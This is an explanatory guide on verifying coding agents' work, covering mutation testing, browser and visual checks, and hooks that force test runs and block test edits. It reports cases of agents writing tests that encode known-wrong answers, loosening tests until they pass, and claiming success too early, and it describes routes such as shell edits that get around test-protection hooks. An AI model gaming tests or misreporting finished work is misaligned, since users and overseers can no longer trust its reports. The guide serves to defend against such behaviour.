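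Many of the scripts were wrong. The researchers checked whether each one reproduced the bug, accepted the developers' fix and left existing behaviour alone. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 15 to 27 percent of the scripts met this standard after the first round, and 31 to 56 percent did after the fourth. Even so, when the researchers replaced the tests with a language model that judged the requirements directly, the resolve rate fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

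That result doesn't contradict ExecCritic's, because the two studies compared tests with different alternatives. Kuang and colleagues showed that imperfect tests worked better than an AI judge, but they didn't try their system with no assessment, the condition that beat the weak tests in ExecCritic. A poor AI judge could have produced worse results than leaving the first patch alone.

The systems also use tests differently. In ExecCritic, a single wrong test can keep sending a correct patch back for revision. REAgent scores each patch by the share of the ten scripts it passes. If no patch passes them all, REAgent uses the requirements that led to the highest-scoring patch. A script that wrongly fails every patch lowers all the scores and may not change which is highest. REAgent also corrects its tests as it learns more about the problem. Neither study separates these effects, so it isn't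 clear how much each one matters.

Revising the tests is also risky because an agent may change them to suit a faulty patch. For an ordinary bug fix, it seems safer to leave the test unchanged and let the agent object to it, as in the fifth step above. If a patch passes nine tests and fails the tenth, the user has reason to check that test before asking for another patch.

### Working out the answers first

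An agent can write better tests without a better model. DeskCheck, a system by Liu and colleagues, has the agent list varied inputs and work out the correct output for each before writing any test code. The name comes from desk checking, in which programmers work through a program by hand.

In a test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro using the model MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck resolved 61 percent of the tasks without this step and 68 percent with it. Both versions wrote and ran tests, so the difference came from reasoning about the answers beforehand. DeskCheck adds similar reasoning at three earlier stages, such as finding the faulty code, and those together raised the rate from 53 to 61 percent. The seven-task gain from this step was the largest from any stage, though on one sample it could be partly luck.

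One task shows what the step can change. The online catalogue Open Library needed a function to recognise items that aren't books. An agent without DeskCheck wrote this:

```python
def is_nonbook(binding, nonbooks):
    return any(word in binding for word in nonbooks)
```

The list `nonbooks` contained names such as "DVD" and "Audio Cassette". The agent tested the function with "DVD", "Audiobook", "paperback" and "Hardcover", and it gave the right answer for all four. The hidden tests also included "dvd" and "audio cassette", which the function failed to recognise because it was case-sensitive. Asking for more tests might only have produced more names copied from the list. DeskCheck's list of inputs included "dvd", an empty string and a missing value. The first run exposed the fault, and the agent corrected it.

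A user can ask for the same thing in a prompt: "Before you write any tests, list the inputs that could behave differently, with the correct result for each and the part of my request it comes from." For the email function, the list might well have included an address with a space. The list is also much easier to read than test code, so the user can correct a wrong expectation before the agent relies on it.

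### How good agents' tests are

The number of tests in a suite is a poor guide to how many faults it would catch. Mutation testing measures this more directly by putting small faults into the program on purpose. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of working mutants that the tests kill. Suppose Claude's email function looks like this:

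```python
def is_valid_email(address):
    name, at, domain = address.partition("@")
    return name != "" and "." in domain[1:]
```

Changing `and` to `or` makes the function accept `ana`, so one of the six sample tests fails and kills the mutant. Changing `domain[1:]` to `domain[0:]` makes it accept `ana@.com`, and another test fails. But all six tests still pass when a mutant drops the condition `name != ""`, so that mutant survives and the score is two out of three. To catch it, the tests need the sample `@example.com`, which has nothing before the @.

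A second measure, the vacuous-test rate, is the share of tests that still pass after someone replaces every function body with code that does nothing. These tests are suspect because they pass without the code they are supposed to check. But the measure can also count useful tests. If `is_valid_email` does nothing, `assert not is_valid_email("ana@.com")` still passes, because the function returns `None` and Python treats `None` as false. Yet that sample address caught a real mistake in Claude's first version. Writing the test as `assert is_valid_email("ana@.com") is False` solves the problem.

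*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026) compares coding agents with human developers on both measures. The researchers removed the developers' tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three agents to write new ones: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.6-sol.

| Measure | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Developers |
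|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants killed, all projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Mutants killed, projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Tests that pass on emptied code | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

On average, all three agents' tests killed more mutants than the developers' did. Their lead was smaller on larger projects, and in the largest group Codex fell slightly behind the developers. Even the projects in that group are small by commercial standards. Claude Code also scored high in large part because it wrote so many tests, an average of 299 per project compared with 47 for Codex. A larger share of its tests passed on emptied code.

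Results are lower when the tests must cover a specific change. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agents' new tests killed 55 to 57 percent of the mutants in the code they targeted, counting only tests that passed on the new version.

A high mutation score also doesn't show that the expected answers are right, since answers copied from a faulty program can still kill mutants. Pasternak and colleagues describe a geometry library that calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². Codex recognised the mistake while writing its tests, but still wrote one requiring an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, where the correct answer is 4π. Its instructions were to finish with every test passing and not to change the program, and a correct test of the area would have failed.

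The researchers found problems of this sort in 75 of the 675 Codex runs they examined. In some, the agent loosened a test until it no longer checked the intended behaviour. In 376 runs, the agent never tried to measure coverage, meaning which lines of the program the tests run.

They then wrote new instructions aimed at these faults. Codex had to list all the source files before choosing what to test, take expected answers from a stated rule or a separate calculation, and look for untested code in a coverage report. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0 to 73.6 percent, and the share of lines the tests ran rose from 92.2 to 96.4 percent. They ran the new instructions only once per project, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also told Codex not to record wrong behaviour as correct just to make the tests pass. A user can go further and ask for a failing test and a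 report whenever the program and its documentation disagree.

### Testing the tests

An agent can do most of the following in a few minutes. Committing the work first makes the deliberate faults easy to undo.

1. Run each test of a fix or a new feature on the old code. It should fail there, for the reason the user expects.
2. Replace the body of the function with one that returns nothing, and run the tests again. Look closely at any test that still passes.
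3. Restore the function and have the agent introduce one small fault at a time, such as reversing a comparison, changing a number by one or removing a condition. At least one test should fail each time. If none does, add a test that would, unless the edit makes no difference to what the program does.
4. Restore the function again and run a coverage report. Add tests for any important code that no test reaches.
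5. Read the expected answers and find where each one came from. The request, the documentation and a separate calculation are all good sources, but the program's own output is not.
6. Ask whether a different correct solution would also pass. In one SWE-bench Pro task that Liu and colleagues examined, the hidden tests called five internal functions by names that appeared only in the developers' fix. DeskCheck had used the same design with different names, so the test code didn't compile and none of the 33 tests ran.

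## Checking a running application

The six tests for `is_valid_email` can't show whether the sign-up form calls that function. To find out, the agent has to start the application and use the form as a customer would. Cherny has Claude test claude.ai/code this way in a browser.

### How an agent uses a browser

The agent runs the command that starts the application on the user's computer, usually at an address such as `localhost:3000`, then opens the page with a browser tool.

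The tool returns mostly text. The page structure lists the headings, fields and buttons with their labels, and the agent uses it to find what to click. The console is the browser's log, where failed requests and crashed scripts appear. A screenshot shows what the text leaves out, such as colours, spacing and overlapping elements.

On the sign-up page, Claude types `ana@.com` into the "Email" field, clicks "Sign up" and reads the page structure again. If the page now shows a welcome message, the form has accepted a bad address. Claude finds the form's code, adds the missing call to `is_valid_email`, reloads the page and repeats these steps. If nothing happens after the click, a screenshot won't show why, but the console may show that the server returned an error, so Claude knows to check the server.

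Some faults appear only when someone uses the page. Classmethod's *Let me try the browser feature of Claude Desktop* describes a login form with a deliberate bug, a reversed check on the email address. The page looks normal until someone submits the form, when correct addresses produce an error.

### Choosing a tool

| Method | When it fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension | Websites, especially pages behind a login | Chrome, Edge or a similar browser, a paid plan from Anthropic, and permission to use the site |
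| Browser in the Claude desktop app | Websites under development | The desktop app and a command that starts the server |
| `/verify` | A single change to any program Claude can launch | A working build and whatever the program depends on, such as a database |
| Playwright | Checks to repeat after every change | Playwright and a browser it can control |
| Phone simulator | Mobile apps | The simulator (on a Mac for iPhone apps) and a tool that lets the agent tap and read the screen |
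| `verify-app` subagent | The same few tasks after every change | Written instructions and one of the tools above |

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, the Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, shares that browser's logins, and hands control back to the user at a login page or CAPTCHA. Because of the shared logins, a wrong click can change real data, and Anthropic warns that the extension "is still risky" despite its safeguards. It is safer to use a test account and allow only the sites the test needs. A pop-up dialog on the page blocks Claude's commands until the user closes it, and the connection can drop during long sessions. The extension doesn't work with an API key or through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock.

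The desktop app has a separate built-in browser. Claude can start the server, take screenshots, fill in forms and fix the problems it finds. Anthropic advises users with an unusual start command to put it in `.claude/launch.json`.

Claude Code includes a `/verify` skill, which confirms a change by building and running the program rather than relying on passing tests. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that Claude works out how to launch the program from files such as the README, which is unreliable if the program needs a database or a multi-step build. The user can solve this by running `/run-skill-generator` once, which gets the program to start from a clean environment and saves the steps that worked. Older versions of Claude Code could run `/verify` unprompted, but now the user has to invoke it.

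Playwright controls a browser from a script, so the agent can write a test once and rerun it after every edit without a model looking at the page again. Open Skill Index's *Claude-skill-registry chrome-browser* recommends Chrome DevTools MCP instead for slow pages or failed requests. That tool can also imitate a phone or a slow connection.

WooCommerce's iPhone developers have a Claude skill for checking their app on a simulator, and the registry SkillsMP has a copy. Claude builds the app, launches it, goes to the affected screens and looks for the expected elements. A reference file describes how to recognise each screen. Claude first checks whether the app is already installed on a running simulator, because then it only has to rebuild and relaunch.

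Cherny's `verify-app` is a subagent with detailed instructions for testing Claude Code from end to end. A version for the sign-up page, saved in `.claude/agents/verify-app.md`, might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: verify-app
description: Test sign-up after any change to the form or the server.
---
1. Start the app with `make dev` and open localhost:3000/signup.
2. Sign up as `ana+test@example.com`. Expect the welcome page.
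3. Sign up as `ana@.com`. Expect an error under the field
   and no new row in the `customers` table.
4. Report pass or fail for each step, with a screenshot
   and any console errors. Don't edit any files.
```

The third step checks the database as well as the page, because a form can show an error and still save the customer.

### Matching a design

Suppose a designer supplies an image of the sign-up page as it should look on a phone. The user saves it in the project and writes:

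> Build the sign-up page to match `signup-mock.png`, which is 390 pixels wide. Open the page at that width and take a screenshot. List every difference from the design, with the element and both values where you can measure them. Fix the differences and take a new screenshot. Stop when you find no differences or after three rounds, then show me the last screenshot and anything still different.

In the first screenshot, the heading runs onto a second line, the button is grey instead of blue, and the link to the login page is missing. Claude lists the differences and fixes them. In the second screenshot, the heading fits on one line, but the gap below it is 40 pixels instead of the 24 in the design. Claude corrects the gap and finds no differences in the third screenshot. Anthropic tells its students that two or three rounds are normal and that each should improve the result.

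The written list lets the user see how Claude interpreted the design. If Claude has mistaken a blue button for a purple one, the user can correct it before another round. The image shows the page in only one state, so Claude needs separate instructions to submit an invalid address and check the error message, or to open the page at laptop width.

Understanding Data's *How to Easily Translate High Fidelity Prototypes into Functional Apps* describes a stricter method for designs that are already working web pages. A script captures the prototype and the new page with the same window size, fonts and animation timing, then counts the pixels that differ. Because the script counts every difference, the agent can't decide that the page is close enough. The method works less well when the design is an image from a drawing program, which may draw letters slightly differently from a browser. A correct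 page could still differ from the image by thousands of pixels.

Comparing the page with its earlier version avoids that problem. The software company Software Mansion documents a method in which the agent captures the screen before and after an edit and reports what changed, including any changes the user didn't ask for.

### An experiment with 20 web applications

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, May 2026, revised in October) tested how much browser checks help an agent that builds a whole web application. The study used 20 applications chosen at random from WebGen-Bench, a benchmark of 101 written descriptions with human-checked requirements.

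Each test described a feature, the steps for trying it and the result a user should see. A language model acting as the tester opened the application, read the page structure and wrote a Playwright command for each click. It then marked the test as pass, fail or partial. After a failure, the coding agent received a report of what the tester had tried and where the test had failed.

The researchers compared three ways of using the tester:

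- **Incremental:** the agent built one feature at a time, and the system reran the tests for earlier features after each attempt.
- **Whole project:** the agent built everything first and then repaired the failures.
- **Agent-led:** the agent had the testing tools and decided when to use them.

The first two allowed up to five rounds of testing, per feature or for the whole project. In the baseline, the agent saw the same tests but had no browser tester. The table gives the average score of the finished applications, with a partial pass counting as half a pass.

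| Coding agent and model | Tester | Baseline | Incremental | Whole project | Agent-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same model | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Minimal agent, MiniMax-M3 | Same model | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| OpenCode, MiniMax-M3 | Same model | 72.0% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Minimal agent, Qwen3.5-397B | Same model | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
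| Minimal agent, Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

Sonnet and MiniMax gained between 15.5 and 23.7 percentage points. The gains held up in OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent with a higher baseline than the minimal agent. But when Qwen tested its own work, two of the three methods lowered its score.

Qwen often reported its own testing mistakes as faults in the application. It could find a button in the page structure, write a command that pointed to the wrong place and then report that the button didn't work. In one case, the same mistake used up all five rounds. In another, Qwen kept rejecting a colour scheme that the final judge accepted. The coding agent responded with unnecessary repairs, and sometimes ran out of rounds before it reached the real faults.

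Qwen could repair its code when the tester's reports were accurate. With Qwen as the tester, 56 percent of test runs failed and the agent abandoned 49 percent of the features. With Sonnet as the tester and Qwen still writing the code, those figures fell to 21 and 12 percent.

In a separate check, the researchers ran their tester on ten tiny applications, each in a correct and a broken version. It caught the fault in all 20 tests of the broken versions but wrongly reported a fault in five of the 20 tests of the correct ones. For example, it looked for a calculator button labelled "Add" when the label was "+". Their results with Qwen suggest that such errors can do harm, since enough false failures made the finished application worse. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call these errors "conservative but safe", on the grounds that they only cause extra repairs. Twenty tests are too few to show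 that the tester never misses a fault, since a tester that missed one in ten would still catch all 20 about 12 percent of the time.

The final scores came from the same human-written requirements that the agents had worked to satisfy, so they don't show how well the applications handled anything else. Sonnet was also always the final judge, and it could have favoured applications that had already passed its own tests. This bias probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because MiniMax gained about as much with its own tester.

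Later rounds sometimes undid earlier work. In the whole-project version with MiniMax and the minimal agent, 14 of the 20 applications got worse from one round to the next at least once, and the average score peaked in the third round. Committing the code after each round lets the user keep the best version. With Sonnet, the extra testing used 1.5 million additional tokens per application in the whole-project method and 4 million in the agent-led method.

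### What models miss on a screen

The tester in that study read the page structure, so its results are little evidence of how well a model judges appearance. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) tested this by giving five leading models 2,765 phone screenshots and asking them to mark anything wrong, with no design to compare against. The researchers had added one fault to most of the pages by changing their code, and 607 pages had none.

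The models reported faults on 18 to 62 percent of the faultless screenshots from real products, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate. In a separate test of text layout, Opus 5.5 found 72 percent of the faults, more than any other model, but also flagged 80 percent of the clean pages. The models found most of the words that were broken in the middle but were much worse at noticing a single word left alone on the last line. They found only 5 to 19 percent of the icons that came from a different design system.

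Wrong findings also led to worse repairs. The researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and screenshots of 85 pages with a small style fault and 40 clean pages. Without any findings, the model fixed 95 percent of the faults but altered 12 percent of the clean pages. With findings from Gemini 4 Argon and an instruction to change nothing else, it fixed only 55 percent of the faults and altered 15 percent of the clean pages. With the correct finding for each fault, it fixed 95 percent and left every clean page alone. Naming a known fault is therefore safer than asking an agent to look for anything wrong, which can lead it to change a page that was fine.

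An agent can compare its work with a design image, but it may miss small differences. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) examined models that write code from a screenshot and found them least reliable on details such as subtle spacing and font size. The models tended to continue a repeated pattern even where the screenshot departed from it. If the designer has deliberately made one card in a row narrower, the agent may make it the same width as the others.

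The same weakness appears outside web design. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little with vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its score for answering consistently from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual tasks.

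The five best models rarely made these errors, answering 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on one try. But comparing a page with a design involves many small judgments. If an agent got each of 20 details right 97 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right only 54 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, whereas an agent with a browser can look up an element's exact position and size instead of estimating them from a picture.

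### Measuring instead of looking

Many questions about appearance have an answer that a script can read from the page:

| Visual question | Condition to measure |
|---|---|
| Does everything fit? | No text is wider than its box, and the page doesn't scroll sideways |
| Is the text readable? | Its contrast with the background is at least 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility minimum |
| Is the button easy to tap? | It is at least 44 pixels wide and high |
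| Do the spacing and fonts match the design? | The browser reports the same values as the design file |
| Do the buttons match each other? | All have the same height, colour and corner radius |
| Is anything missing? | The page shows as many items as the data contains |
| Did the images load? | No image request failed |
| Did the other pages stay the same? | Their screenshots match the saved ones |

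This Playwright test covers three conditions for the sign-up page:

```js
import { test, expect } from "@playwright/test";

test("sign-up page on a phone", async ({ page }) => {
  await page.setViewportSize({ width: 390, height: 844 });
  await page.goto("http://localhost:3000/signup");

  const fits = await page.evaluate(() => {
    const root = document.documentElement;
    return root.scrollWidth <= root.clientWidth;
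  });
  expect(fits).toBe(true);

  const button = page.getByRole("button", { name: "Sign up" });
  await expect(button).toHaveCSS("border-radius", "12px");

  await page.getByLabel("Email").fill("ana@.com");
  await button.click();
  await expect(page.getByText("Enter a valid email")).toBeVisible();
});
```

The check fails if the page scrolls sideways, if the button's corners have the wrong radius, or if a bad address produces no error message. The failure message shows Claude which line failed and, for the button, the expected and actual radius.

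It makes sense to run these checks before asking a model to look at a screenshot. *Editable Visual Design* (2026) describes a system in which a script first looks for overflowing elements and files that failed to load, then a model reviews the page's balance, alignment and readability. Measurement works especially well for accessibility. According to *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026), repair systems with accessibility as an explicit goal removed between half and nearly all of the reported violations.

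Teams can write down their own visual rules too. In July, Anthropic described a `/design` skill that some members of the Claude Code team use to compare interface changes with the guidelines in `DESIGN.md`. Claude can measure whether a page follows a rule such as "use 16 pixels between cards", but it has to rely on its own taste to apply "keep the layout airy". A person still has to judge whether a page looks inviting or whether a new customer would know what to do next. Claude can save that person time by supplying screenshots of the page in each state.

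## Making sure the check is run

Claude can hand back its work without checking it, even when the project has good tests, a browser tool and a single `make check` command. There are five ways to require the check. According to Anthropic, the methods that take longer to set up need less watching afterwards.

| Method | What triggers it | What it guarantees | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the prompt | The user types it | Nothing | Claude judges the task finished |
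| A block in CLAUDE.md | Every new session | Claude has the instruction but may not follow it | Claude judges the task finished |
| A skill | The user types its name, or Claude finds it relevant | Claude gets the same written steps each time | Claude judges the steps finished |
| A `/goal` condition | The end of each turn | A second model looks for evidence in the conversation | The condition holds or proves impossible, the user clears it, or the run stalls or fails |
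| A Stop hook | Claude tries to finish | A script runs the check | The script passes, or Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row |

### Instructions in the prompt and CLAUDE.md

For a single task, a line in the prompt may be enough: "Run `make check` when you finish, fix whatever fails, and show me the output." It needs no setup, but the user has to remember to type it.

An instruction in CLAUDE.md applies to every session. This block, adapted from a sample in Anthropic's course, uses the `make check` command from the email example:

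```markdown
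## Verifying your work

- While working: `pytest tests/test_signup.py`
- Before you finish: `make check` (must exit 0, no tests skipped)
- If a test fails, fix the code. Don't edit, skip or delete the test.
  If you think the test is wrong, stop and explain why.

Don't call a task done until `make check` passes.
Include the end of its output in your report.
```

The `/context` command shows whether Claude has loaded CLAUDE.md. If the file has grown so long that Claude keeps breaking a rule in it, Anthropic suggests cutting every line that can be removed without causing mistakes. Adding a word such as "IMPORTANT" to the rule can also help. But Anthropic calls the file's instructions advisory and recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time.

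### Do agents follow written instructions?

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obey CLAUDE.md and similar files. The researchers collected 621 versions of these files from 268 public projects, along with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. One language model picked out instructions that leave a trace in the code, such as a rule for naming functions, and another wrote a script to check each one. The researchers could test 2,053 instructions against at least one commit.

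On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 percent of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4 percent of the instructions every time and 37.3 percent never. Half the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely, but the split remained among instructions that applied to at least five. A user who sees Claude obey one rule in the file therefore can't assume that it obeys the others.

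Agents followed testing instructions 49.2 percent of the time and instructions about how to write the code 63.6 percent of the time. Claude Code's overall rate was 52.2 percent and GitHub Copilot's was 66.0 percent, but their files contained different instructions, so Copilot isn't necessarily better at following them.

None of these figures measure how often agents run the tests. A commit doesn't record the commands run before it, so the researchers had to leave out instructions like "run the linter". Their measurements are also rough, since only 67 of the 94 scripts they inspected by hand correctly checked the instruction. Some scripts were too strict because they treated an example in the file as the rule, and many reported success when they found nothing relevant to check.

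Voria and colleagues summarise an earlier study that offers better evidence about commands. In it, Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents use tools named in a context file far more often than tools the file doesn't name. That is a good reason to write the exact test command in the file.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether the files improve the finished code. Khatri gave Claude Code 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex 17 tasks from three Python projects. The agents did each task three times with no context file, three times with the file in the prompt, and three times with reference pages they could open when needed. Khatri then checked the 288 results with hidden tests.

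| Agent | No context file | File in the prompt | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Khatri estimates that a study with 17 tasks would detect a true improvement of 30 percentage points only 57 percent of the time. Detecting an improvement of 10 points reliably would take at least 120 tasks.

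Khatri also looked at the runs that nearly passed and found mistakes that a general guide was unlikely to prevent. In one task, an agent had to make a library renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure instead.

The file for opshin, a compiler, did seem to change how Claude tested its work. It included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the same text on a page it could open. The average run also fell from 45 minutes to 34. These averages come from a handful of tasks, and the number of full-suite runs fell on only three of the four that Khatri could compare, so the effect is uncertain.

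The result doesn't count against Cherny's tip, because the agents could run the projects' existing tests in all three conditions. The experiment tested ways of giving them background information, not whether having a check helps.

### Where a verification skill runs

A check with several steps would take up too much of CLAUDE.md, so it fits better in a skill. Claude Code loads the skill's full instructions only when the user types the skill's name or Claude finds it relevant. If the skill's description is vague, Claude may not recognize that the skill is relevant and may leave it unused.

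Anthropic's guide includes a small example skill, `verify-log-hygiene`. It has Claude read the error-handling code and confirm that each log entry includes the request's ID but not its contents. On the sign-up server, this could catch an error handler that copies customers' email addresses into a log. The user can run a skill like this in four places.

The simplest way to run the check is on request, by typing `/verify-log-hygiene`. This suits checks that are needed only occasionally, such as a security scan before a commit. Once the user is running the skill after every change, it makes sense to automate running it.

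A check that applies to one kind of work can go inside the skill for that work. Anthropic's example is a skill that creates a new interface component, then runs a linter and fixes any errors. The combined skill is worth trying on a new task, because Claude may skip the added step. This method works only for skills the user can edit, since an update would overwrite changes to a skill from a plugin.

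For those skills, and for checks that several kinds of work share, the user can chain one skill to another. A short wrapper called `safe-refactor` runs Anthropic's `/simplify` skill to tidy the code, then a second skill to confirm that the public functions haven't changed. A chain uses more tokens and makes it harder to run one step alone, so it suits steps that always belong together.

Finally, GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs when code changes, can start the skill on every pull request. Changes from teammates who don't know about the check then go through it too. Anthropic advises waiting to set this up until the chain has stopped changing, because every later adjustment affects the whole team. GitHub starts the job automatically, but Claude still has to carry out the written steps correctly.

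### A goal with a separate evaluator

According to Inventive HQ, Claude Code gained the `/goal` command on 11 May 2026, four months after Cherny's thread. The user types a condition, and Claude starts working towards it. At the end of each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible and gives a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance.

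The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it relies entirely on what Claude has put in the conversation. Anthropic recommends a condition with a measurable result, a stated way to prove it and any limits on what may change. For the sign-up form, that might be:

```text
/goal make check exits 0 after your last edit, with its output shown
and no tests skipped. git diff shows no changes under tests/.
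Or stop after 15 turns.
```

The words "after your last edit" matter. Without them, the evaluator could accept a successful run from before a later edit broke something.

Costa, a programmer who has written a book on testing, describes how a weaker condition failed. Costa's first goals listed what a feature should do, such as disabling a button while a form was submitting, but didn't mention tests. Claude often reported success too early, and Costa had to find the missed cases by hand. The revised goals required the linter and tests to pass, and new tests to cover the new behaviour. They also told Claude to run these checks after every patch, because it sometimes didn't keep the tests passing as it worked.

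Claude Code can stop working toward a goal before meeting it. It clears the goal if the evaluator judges the condition impossible, or if a turn fails because of something the user has to fix, such as an exhausted credit balance. If Claude goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops but leaves the goal in place. A usage limit pauses the goal. The user can end it at any time with `/goal clear`.

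### A Stop hook

A Stop hook runs a script whenever Claude finishes responding. If the script reports a failure, Claude Code sends its message back to Claude and the turn continues. The result depends on the script's exit code, so neither Claude nor a second model decides whether the check passed.

A project can register the hook in `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "Stop": [{
      "hooks": [{
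        "type": "command",
        "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/run-checks.sh",
        "args": []
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The script runs the project's usual command and gives Claude the last 20 lines if it fails:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR" || exit 2

if ! OUTPUT=$(make check 2>&1); then
  echo "make check failed. Fix the code, not the tests." >&2
  printf '%s\n' "$OUTPUT" | tail -n 20 >&2
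  exit 2
fi
```

On macOS and Linux, the user also has to make the file executable with `chmod +x`.

A hook must return exit code 2 to stop Claude from finishing. With most other error codes, Claude Code shows a notice and lets Claude finish. The test runner pytest returns 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only runs `pytest` would let Claude finish with failing tests. Breaking a test on purpose is a good way to confirm that the hook works.

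The hook also runs after replies that change no code, such as an answer to a question, so a slow test suite becomes a nuisance. One solution is to run the fast tests in the hook and the full suite on each pull request. By default, Claude Code gives the hook's script ten minutes to finish.

Anthropic's best practices guide says that Claude Code overrides a Stop hook after eight consecutive blocks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* adds that the count returns to zero each time Claude calls a tool, so the limit only ends a run in which Claude keeps replying without calling one. If Claude edits a file after each failure, the count never reaches eight, and the run can continue until it hits some other limit. To prevent this, the hook script can count failed checks and let Claude stop after, for example, ten, with a message that the check is still failing.

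Anthropic's guide to hooks suggests a simpler fix for a hook that hits the limit, which is to have the script let Claude finish if a Stop hook has already made it continue. But then the hook blocks only once, so Claude can finish on the second attempt with the tests still failing.

Some conditions are hard to check with a script, such as whether Claude has done everything the user asked. For these, a Stop hook can ask a model. It can also start a subagent that reads files and runs commands before deciding. Anthropic still calls the subagent version experimental and prefers scripts for production work.

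### Blocking edits to the tests

A second hook can keep Claude from changing the tests during a bug fix. It runs before Claude edits or writes a file and blocks the change if the file is protected:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
FILE=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path') || exit 2

case "$FILE" in
  */tests/*|*/Makefile|*/.claude/*)
    echo "This file is frozen. If a test is wrong, explain why." >&2
    exit 2 ;;
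esac
```

Claude Code sends details of the planned edit to the script, which uses a small program called `jq` to extract the file's path. The list of protected files includes the Makefile and the `.claude` folder because Claude could otherwise weaken `make check` or the hooks. In the settings file, the hook goes under `PreToolUse` with the matcher `Edit|Write`, so it runs only for those two tools.

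This leaves a gap, because Claude can also change a file with a shell command such as `sed`. The Stop hook can close most of it by comparing the protected files with the commit that saved the test:

```bash
if ! git diff --quiet "$TEST_COMMIT" -- tests Makefile .claude; then
  echo "A protected file has changed. Restore it." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

Here `TEST_COMMIT` holds the ID of that commit. The comparison should come before `make check` in the script. It detects changes to the saved test, even if Claude has committed them, but not new files that Git isn't tracking yet. Anthropic also suggests reviewing fixes and rejecting any that change a test, which requires no setup.

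The block applies even when the user has turned off permission prompts. The one exception Anthropic lists is that, on some personal setups, a mod (a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code) can approve an edit the hook blocked.

A permanent block would also stop Claude from writing tests for new features, so the user can instead put the hook in a skill for fixing bugs. According to Anthropic, such a hook takes effect when someone invokes the skill and lasts for the rest of the session. Claude can therefore write and commit the test in one session, then use the skill in a new session to change the program.

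### Long unattended runs

These methods matter more when nobody is watching Claude work. For very long tasks, Cherny's January thread also suggested a plugin called ralph-wiggum, as an alternative to a second agent or a Stop hook that starts the check.

The plugin is based on a method from the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after a character in *The Simpsons*. The method gives the agent the same prompt again and again. At its simplest, it is one line of shell script:

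```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude -p; done
```

Each repetition starts a new session with an empty context window. Claude learns what it has already done from the files and commit history, then continues. The prompt might tell it to choose the next unfinished item in a list, complete it, run the tests and commit the result. The line above never stops by itself.

The ralph-wiggum plugin keeps Claude in one session and uses a Stop hook to send the prompt again each time Claude tries to finish. The loop ends when Claude prints an agreed phrase or reaches a maximum number of repetitions. The phrase shows only that Claude considers the work done, so the prompt should instruct Claude to print it only after a specified check passes. Staying in one session also lets old attempts build up in the context window, which Huntley's original method avoids.

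By the middle of 2026, some programmers were automating the prompting too. In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) quotes Cherny as saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore" and "My job is to write loops". These loops are programs or scheduled instructions that find work, give it to an agent and determine what happens next.

In Osmani's own example, the loop runs every morning. An agent reads the previous day's test failures, open issues and recent commits, then writes the problems worth fixing to a file. For each one, a second agent drafts a fix in a separate copy of the project, and a third reviews it. The loop opens pull requests for the finished fixes and leaves anything it can't handle for Osmani. The file also records what the agents have tried, since they remember nothing from one day to the next.

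Claude Code now has a `/loop` command, which repeats a prompt at a set interval while the user's computer is on, and a `/schedule` command, which runs it in the cloud. For example, Anthropic suggests a loop that looks at a pull request every five minutes, answers review comments and fixes failing tests. Anthropic describes users handing over the check to Claude first, then the decision to stop, then the trigger and finally the prompt. It makes sense to start with the check, because a loop with an unreliable check will keep repeating its mistakes.

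Cloud sessions don't read the settings file in the user's home folder, so the Stop hook has to be in the project's own settings. Otherwise, the scheduled run may go ahead without it.

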